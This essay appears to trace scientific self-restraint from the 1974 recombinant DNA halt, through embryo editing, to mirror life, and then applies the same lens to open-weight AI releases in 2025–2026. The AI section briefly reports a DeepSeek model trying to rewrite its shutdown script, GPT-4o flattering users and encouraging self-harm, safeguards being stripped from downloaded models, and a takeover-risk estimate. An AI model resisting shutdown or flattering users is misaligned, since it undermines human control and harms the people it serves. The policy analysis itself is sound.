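Biologists have several times tried to restrain their own field, whereas in the weapons cases governments restrained themselves or each other. Biologists did this in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes, and in the 2010s, when editing the DNA of human embryos became practical. In 2024 some asked everyone to stop working towards a kind of organism that nobody can yet build. Scientists can refuse to fund, publish or work with a colleague who ignores these limits, but this matters only to a colleague who needs their funding, journals or collaboration.

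### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that researchers have joined together, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and an instructor there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), but he consulted colleagues, found that he couldn't rule out the danger, and dropped the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a much easier method that would soon let many other laboratories do what Berg had given up.

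In July 1974, eleven scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile work. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although few people had more to gain from the technique. Grace notes that the group kept the list short partly so that more scientists would accept it.

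Many scientists objected to the halt, but Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for an American bioethics commission, reports no known violation. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, though, so this is evidence only about work that other scientists would have heard of. The Soviet government was then setting up a secret programme to engineer germs for weapons, and it sent scientists to the meeting about the research's dangers.

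That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody, and Grace reports that his talk scared the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The participants voted overwhelmingly to resume the research under strict precautions, with a few experiments still off limits. Cohen voted against the recommendations, as did James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Cohen and Boyer later complained that others had been too afraid to speak or vote as they believed, which would mean the norm already had some force.

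In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the recommendations. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines matched each type of experiment with precautions. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Anyone with an NIH grant had to comply. Companies did not have to, but apparently did anyway.

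### Why biologists complied

Scientists observed the halt before there were any NIH guidelines, which came out two years after the letter. The risk of losing funding for breaking the guidelines, the usual explanation for scientists' restraint, therefore doesn't fully explain the halt. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's oversight committee, gives this explanation in his foreword to the memoir by Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time. Federal agencies paid for most gene-splicing research in the United States, so the risk was real once the guidelines were in place.

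The field was small, which helped. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalls in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that so few researchers could splice genes then that it was more or less possible to control the work. Cohen controlled a ring of DNA that other laboratories needed for the new method, and he shared it on condition that they did not use it for the most worrying experiments. It also helped that the halt lasted only seven months and that everyone knew a meeting would review it. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

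Scientists restrained themselves before any law required it, partly because they also feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't. Members had introduced two bills by early 1977 and introduced fourteen more over the next few years, but none became law. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes the failure of the leading bill partly to animosity between two House committee chairmen.

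The case of Charles Thomas of Harvard is good evidence that the guidelines restrained people who did not believe in them. Thomas publicly called the dangers "imaginary". In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and the NIH suspended his gene-splicing grants for five months while it investigated. It found confusion over paperwork, and members of his laboratory confirmed that he had followed the guidelines.

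Cook-Deegan describes two real breaches. In one of them, in early 1977, Axel Ullrich of the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat gene for insulin using a ring of DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. He had apparently misunderstood the procedure, and he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with permitted materials. His superiors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the mistake. A reporter revealed the breach that September, and the Senate held hearings, but the NIH took no further action.

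Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules in 1980 when he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to show the investigation report to anyone reviewing his applications. His experiment also violated the rules that protect human subjects, which Cook-Deegan considers the more serious offence. Because those rules had the force of law, the penalties are only partial evidence of how seriously biologists took their own norm.

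As the experiments continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed its guidelines, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) count millions of experiments over twenty years with no documented harm to public health, and mention that good high schools now teach the technique. Walters estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. The people who had advocated this caution wanted to drop it once the evidence was reassuring, so it was not a taboo.

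### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was because the meeting was short and these applications seemed too speculative to discuss. Berg also credits the meeting's success to their decision to stick to scientific questions.

Critics think the organisers chose the question that suited them. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they reduced the issue to whether dangerous organisms might escape from a laboratory. They therefore ignored what would happen when companies released modified crops on purpose, and who would profit, which were questions that caused decades of conflict. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that this kind of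 self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but leads to distrust later.

The scientists also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A broader agenda might have served the public better, but it would probably have made agreement harder.

Another problem with letting researchers judge their own field was that they tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed this. Even Pollack, whose telephone call started the discussion, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

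### The first edited babies

A change to the DNA of an early embryo can reach the resulting person's eggs or sperm, and their descendants may inherit it. Biologists objected to such changes long before they could make them. In the 1980s the NIH committee said it would "not at present entertain proposals" to make them, and in 1990 Germany made them a crime. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists believed such attempts "should not even be considered" without proof of benefit and complete safety. Cook-Deegan observed that this restraint was easy when nobody could make the changes reliably or think of an urgent reason to try.

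CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made editing human embryos practical from about 2012. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, were among the scientists who called for restraint in March 2015. That December an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with editing embryos for birth until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. That month Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. Much of Europe already prohibited them. Chinese ministry rules forbade the practice but carried no criminal penalty.

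The scientific consensus then became less strict. In 2017 the American national academies of science and medicine concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under close oversight. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took this as permission. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent transmission, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for little benefit. Neither girl carried the natural mutation that He had meant to copy. A third edited child was born in 2019.

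More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment "crazy". Baltimore, who chaired the summit, described it as "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. The norm had no criminal law behind it until 2021, when China responded to the breach by making it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

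The summit's organisers called He's work irresponsible, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, complained to Michigan Public (2018) about "mixed messages" from organisers who were "surprisingly gung-ho". David Liu, a chemist who develops gene-editing tools, wanted a formal moratorium. Some of He's critics thought editing babies was wrong in itself, but many objected to bad medicine done too soon and in secret.

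He Jiankui's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. He hid the work and forged the approval, which suggests he knew that others would stop him. But he had also prepared promotional videos, so he seems to have expected his colleagues to forgive him once healthy babies were born.

### The people who knew

At least four American scientists had known something of He's plans and did not alert the public. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, he replied, "I'm glad for you, but I'd rather not be kept in the loop". Mello warned that He was risking the child's health, but remained an adviser to the company. Three Stanford scientists also knew something of He's intentions. The university later cleared them of taking part and found that they had raised serious concerns with him.

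Greely (2019) explains what scientists would have risked by reporting a colleague who was editing embryos for birth. Scientists rely on confidentiality when they review each other's papers and grant applications, and they fear that a rival will publish their ideas first. Someone who informs on a colleague will almost certainly ruin the relationship. The norm prohibited editing embryos for birth but did not cover what to do when a colleague confided that he was doing it, so scientists followed their habit of discretion. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report such work.

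Private disapproval was enough to make Berg postpone his experiment after Pollack telephoned him in 1971. Berg was willing to doubt himself, and he had to keep working among the people who were worried. He Jiankui heard similar objections and went ahead. Anyone who wants a norm against work that outsiders can't see will have to persuade insiders to report it.

### Companies take up the goal

Berg and his colleagues had mostly worked with government money. In 2025 private investors began paying for research on embryo editing. The American start-ups doing this research included Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, and Preventive raised about $30 million. In March 2026 Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, launched another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics hopes to show that the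 benefits of editing out disease-causing genes exceed the risks.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has suggested getting around the federal restrictions through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. The account is hostile, and the group campaigns against germline editing. Her company's ethics statement limits it to severe and well-understood diseases. An interviewer quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen* asked whether she would always oppose editing to enhance healthy children. She paused and said, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that."

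Scientific societies have answered with calls for delay. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, describes a joint appeal for a moratorium by the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), its American counterpart, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field. That November, ISCT (2025) went further and urged regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who edits embryos for birth outside established ethical and legal frameworks. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons to wait at least ten years: lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. The first reason is strong because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several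 embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Companies that use gene therapy to treat existing patients also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, since a scandal over edited babies could damage them.

A start-up with private investors can survive without a public grant, so public funders have less power over it than the NIH had over Cline. Shunning hasn't worked well either. People who propose a taboo practice are supposed to lose standing, but Tie has gained a platform as well as plenty of criticism. The Hastings Center, a respected bioethics institute, invited her to a public debate in April 2026, and the journal *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion piece by her in September.

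Opponents also disagree about what they want. In June 2026 a laboratory at Columbia University posted new results on base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, in human embryos. In response, Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaigning group, states its position in the title of *A Ban, Not a Moratorium, on Human Embryo Modification*. Cook-Deegan remarks that people sometimes say "moratorium" when they mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". That vagueness can unite people who think the act is wrong with people who think it is premature, but they will disagree about whether to allow the technique if it becomes safe.

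### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed form of amino acids and their DNA from the right-handed form of a sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins, which interest drug developers because the body is slow to break them down. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years until someone could.

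The property that makes mirror molecules attractive as drugs would make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their hosts in the same way. If a mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no left or right form, it might multiply with few natural enemies. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support work towards that goal. The accompanying 300-page report, summarised by McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, warns that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

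The 38 authors included some of the people best placed to pursue mirror life. Jack Szostak is a Nobel laureate who studies how cells might be built from simple parts, and Craig Venter led the team that made the first cell with a synthetic genome. Kate Adamala had held a US government grant to work towards a mirror cell, but she gave up that goal. Her decision is better evidence of a norm than agreement from biologists who never wanted to build a mirror cell.

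Discussion of mirror life spread quickly. It was a topic at a meeting of about 300 people in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and scientists held conferences on it in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. *Astrobiology.com*, in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, also lists the National University of Singapore among the planned hosts. A bioethics committee that advises UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. That advice is not binding, and a refusal by the main public funders to support the work would matter more, because the project would probably need their funding for many years.

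It is harder to agree on limits for the research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Cells make proteins with ribosomes. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce long mirror proteins much more easily, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria want most research on mirror molecules to continue, and some chemists oppose any limit on mirror ribosomes. "No mirror bacteria" is a clear line, like the one against nuclear weapons, but a laboratory could do nearly all the preparation without crossing it.

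Mirror life doesn't exist yet, but the 1899 promise on gas shells and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers suggest that an early prohibition can be useful. It also helps that nobody has built a career or a company on selling mirror life. But the case against it rests on forecasts that nobody can safely test by making the organism. If later research showed that immune systems cope well with mirror bacteria, the objection would presumably fade, as the objection to gene splicing did. The scientists who raised it left room for that. For now this is a strong precautionary norm among the scientists involved, and it could become a taboo if their students learn to regard a mirror cell as something a decent biologist doesn't make.

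### Benefits, numbers and money

Biologists paused part of their work on gene splicing even though it held the most promise and was already letting them study questions they couldn't study before. They could do so because the pause was brief and the field was small, and later because the NIH could cut off their grants. Imperiale doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widely available.

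Embryo editing offers most couples much less, yet restraint has been harder to maintain. A fertility clinic and a competent gene-editing laboratory could attempt it together, with money from patients or investors. A company would need only a small group of customers, such as the few couples who cannot have an unaffected child by testing embryos, or wealthy parents who might one day pay for enhancement. AI developers resemble these companies more than the biologists of 1974, because they too raise most of their money from investors and customers.

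Mirror bacteria offer little that chemists could not get in other ways. Nobody can make them yet, and the few laboratories that might try depend heavily on public or charitable money. These conditions are unusually favorable to a norm against making them, so the success of such a norm would be weak evidence that scientists can give up something profitable.

The four questions give these answers:

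| Question | Gene splicing | Editing embryos for birth | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people decline something usable and advantageous? | Yes, for seven months, and then they accepted costly precautions | Only in part, because nobody has shown that the technique is safe | Not yet, though a few scientists gave up a research goal |
| Did they give reasons of right and wrong? | Some spoke of a duty to the public, but safety dominated | Yes, alongside arguments that it is too early | Mostly safety, on a catastrophic scale |
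| How did people respond to a breach? | Ullrich destroyed his bacteria; Cline lost his post and grants | Scientists condemned He and a court jailed him, but people who knew had stayed silent | No known breach |
| Did the restraint last when it became costly? | The NIH relaxed it as the risks came to look small | It is weakening as investors arrive, although nobody has announced another edited child since 2019 | Untested |

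Embryo editing was closest to being taboo when nobody could do it well. If a company now uses it to produce a healthy child whose parents had no other way to avoid a terrible disease, critics will find that much harder to condemn than the work of He Jiankui, whose patients had a safer alternative.

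## Releasing the weights of dangerous AI models

Many companies defend publishing model weights, even though a taboo against it seems easy to build. Everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, and the line between publishing and not publishing is clear. In July 2026, more than two hundred companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, and the best-known company that refused to sign soon explained that it had never wanted a ban. More developers now accept a narrower rule, that nobody should release a powerful model in any form before testing it for dangerous capabilities.

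### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025 and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and finds no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

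The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on what users send and receive, and watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Only the training comes with the weights. Someone who downloads a model decides whether to run any filters and has no account for the developer to close. The filters can make a large difference. In late November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite the shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them.

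Casper and colleagues report that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the person doing it means no harm, and that people have shared thousands of text models altered specifically to remove those refusals. They say that, with enough effort, someone can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult.

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Some researchers have greatly reduced what a model knows about dangerous biology this way. One team's filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another group found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter, because fixing software flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them.

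### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to set a norm against publishing weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and said it would not publish the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a much smaller version and called withholding the full one an experiment, which it hoped would start a discussion among other developers. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They also complained that withholding the model prevented academics from studying it.

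OpenAI's experiment with releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages did restrain at least one person. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had built his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI's staff he decided not to, partly because he did not want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter more for later models. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

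Like the gene-splicing halt of 1974, the GPT-2 delay was short, and the people who had asked for caution dropped it when no harm appeared. But Berg's colleagues had more control over their field, because Cohen could refuse to share his ring of DNA with a laboratory that would not accept the limits. OpenAI had nothing comparable to withhold from two graduates with access to cloud computing. OpenAI had also warned about a model that turned out to be fairly harmless, which probably made later warnings less persuasive.

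In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, and kept the weights to itself. From then on, its safety reasons for withholding weights were hard to separate from its commercial ones. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked the weights about a week later. Two American senators wrote to Meta to complain. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version for both companies and researchers to use.

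Chinese developers went further. DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing weights too. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report that Chinese companies made 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing them, even though China blocks the site. Open release attracts users who might otherwise pay an American company. Loke and Casper add that Chinese officials value it as a way to modernise industry and soften the effect of American limits on chip exports.

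Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. By October 2026 the gap had narrowed to a few months, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), although closed models still held the top eight places in a widely used ranking. These comparisons exclude unreleased models. If the gap stays at a few months, any capability a closed developer sells under close supervision in spring will be available for anyone to download by autumn or winter.

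### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. The Trump administration began to discuss restrictions. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could impose sanctions on foreign developers that were "stealing from our great companies". He meant distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. In June Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, had told a Senate committee that Alibaba had distilled its models on a record scale. Some alleged that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that it could have, because Fable 5 had not been available for long enough.

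Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies had been warning officials about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's position was softer. Its spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese developers was not an argument against openness and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

Other companies organised against restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Masnick says Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers use, put it together, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft led the effort. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed. They argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They said open weights let many outsiders look for flaws and develop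 safeguards, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

The original list of signatories did not include Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the three leading developers of closed models, and their absence drew attention. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic still did not sign, and that critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

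Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Monday 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He saw no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses rarely engage in terrorism or hacking. He wanted instead to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their own systems, but did not agree that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The next day he signed a different letter, which asked the American government to help make it possible to slow the automation of AI research.

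People who propose doing something taboo are supposed to lose standing. In July 2026, three companies lost standing because others suspected them of wanting to forbid open release, and two of them changed their position within days. This looks like a small norm cascade of the kind Finnemore and Sikkink describe, but in favour of openness. The late signatures are weak evidence of what those companies believe, since signing did not oblige anyone to publish a model, and Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed. A company could also defend open weights in general and oppose publishing a particular model without contradicting itself.

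The campaign seems to have worked. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (August 2026) reported that the government's new voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models, and attributed this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

### Lives, power and profit

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He estimated that if developers published the weights of models with that ability, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation. Most of that number comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. He counted around 30 million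 COVID deaths and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percent. (Exactly 0.1 percent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a chance about three times as high, or worse pandemics.) The estimate depends heavily on how many competent people want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows.

Greenblatt valued this damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth as much. But he thought that people who worry most about AI escaping human control should not campaign against releasing such models. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and thought open models could reduce it by letting researchers outside the big companies examine how they work and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Even a small reduction in a risk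 that large might save more people than the releases would kill. He would not campaign for publishing the weights either, and described publishing them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

The weakest part of Greenblatt's case is the benefit to safety research. A reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large models and worked mostly with small ones, which are much less dangerous to publish. Casper and colleagues do cite independent safety research on R1, one of the large models. Greenblatt also dismissed opposing open release early to set a precedent, because it would mean a big political fight for a doubtful gain. Price's history of poison gas suggests he may have been too quick to do so, since a ban that delegates thought unimportant in 1899 helped later governments agree on a stronger one.

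Greenblatt expected to change his mind about open release once models could either speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Developers may be close to building models that can speed up research this much. Willison mentions that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, designed a chip to run a small model.

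Supporters of open release are more worried about who controls AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Users of a closed model depend on its developer and on any government that can pressure the developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nobody could have taken away a model that users had already downloaded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since scientists can study and modify open models much more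 freely.

Open models can also help defenders. Earlier in 2026, unreleased AI models broke into Hugging Face. Wei (2026) uses the attack to argue that closed models are not inherently safer, in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. One successful defence doesn't show whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and the answer may differ between kinds of attack. A company can sometimes repair software within hours of learning about a flaw. But Amodei points out that making and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes years even when everything goes well, while an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might need little time and only widely available materials.

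MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered. This shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not whether its instructions would have worked.

A taboo on open release would benefit companies that sell closed models, because free models are their cheapest competition. Sacks calls such restrictions regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the businesses they are supposed to control. Masnick makes a similar charge, noting that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Amodei admits that a ban would shield American developers but says this was never his aim. He opposed the ban even though it would have helped his company directly, but limits on chips and distillation would hold back the same Chinese competitors.

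Anthropic's commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Casper's co-authors, who include people from universities, the British government's AI Security Institute and Hugging Face itself, describe the same technical dangers. But the motive does make Anthropic a poor norm entrepreneur on this subject. Kate Adamala had already given up her own project when she asked other biologists not to make mirror bacteria. Anthropic has no open-weight business to give up, so open-weight developers would be much more persuasive if they decided to withhold a model's weights.

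### Testing first

Some of these developers have started to set conditions for releasing weights. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. A week after the open letter, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which had recently published two open-weight models, argued for testing models before releasing them in stages. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. OpenAI had tried a similar approach with GPT-2.

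In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish the weights of any model that is better at hacking than all existing models. In November, another Chinese developer, Tencent, released an open model, Hy4, after limiting the cybersecurity data in its training to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

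On 3 December DeepSeek published the most detailed policy so far. It decides separately whether to offer a model through its own website and whether to publish the weights. It tests every model it may publish without the safeguards of its online service, since downloaders won't have them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people on a large scale, and loss of human control. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each danger:

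| Tier | How the model compares with others | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model | After an ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | After further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading frontier models | Only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

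DeepSeek's policy requires an ethics committee to approve publication in the upper two tiers, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

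DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have already released. This makes some sense because a model weaker than one anybody can already download adds little danger. But each stronger release lets the next developer publish a more capable model without extra scrutiny. If a careless company publishes a model that is very good at designing viruses, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one after an ordinary assessment. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier has the same weakness. Under a taboo, a developer would refuse to publish a dangerous model even if another developer had already published a more dangerous one.

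Some people think testing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards that made the model pass. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too. DeepSeek's method of testing the model without its filters is a better answer, at least for the filters. MacCarthy also wants governments to ban models that fail, and argues that they could enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He concedes that this would not reach foreign services unless other governments, especially China's, cooperated.

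Loke and Casper see open weights as a good subject for that cooperation, because any researcher in either country can download a model and check it against a shared standard. Such checks don't require governments to trust each other, and they could expose a developer that lied about its tests, much as seismometers expose a nuclear test. But outsiders can only run them after the weights are public, which is too late to stop the release.

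### Models that companies held back

Companies have chosen not to sell access to several closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before other developers caught up. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model, and it gave up sales by doing so. But the decision also publicised the model's capabilities and let large potential customers try it, which offset some of the lost sales.

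OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Commercial motives may have contributed, since a model that deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. Politics may have mattered too. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reports that the decision came just as President Trump was preparing to draw attention to America's AI race. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

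These decisions were voluntary, but companies made them under government scrutiny. The administration set up its voluntary reviews in June, after Mythos had shown the damage such models could do to computer security. MacCarthy calls the reviews "voluntary in name only", because officials can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. A company that holds a model back in these conditions may be acting on conscience or trying to avoid a government order.

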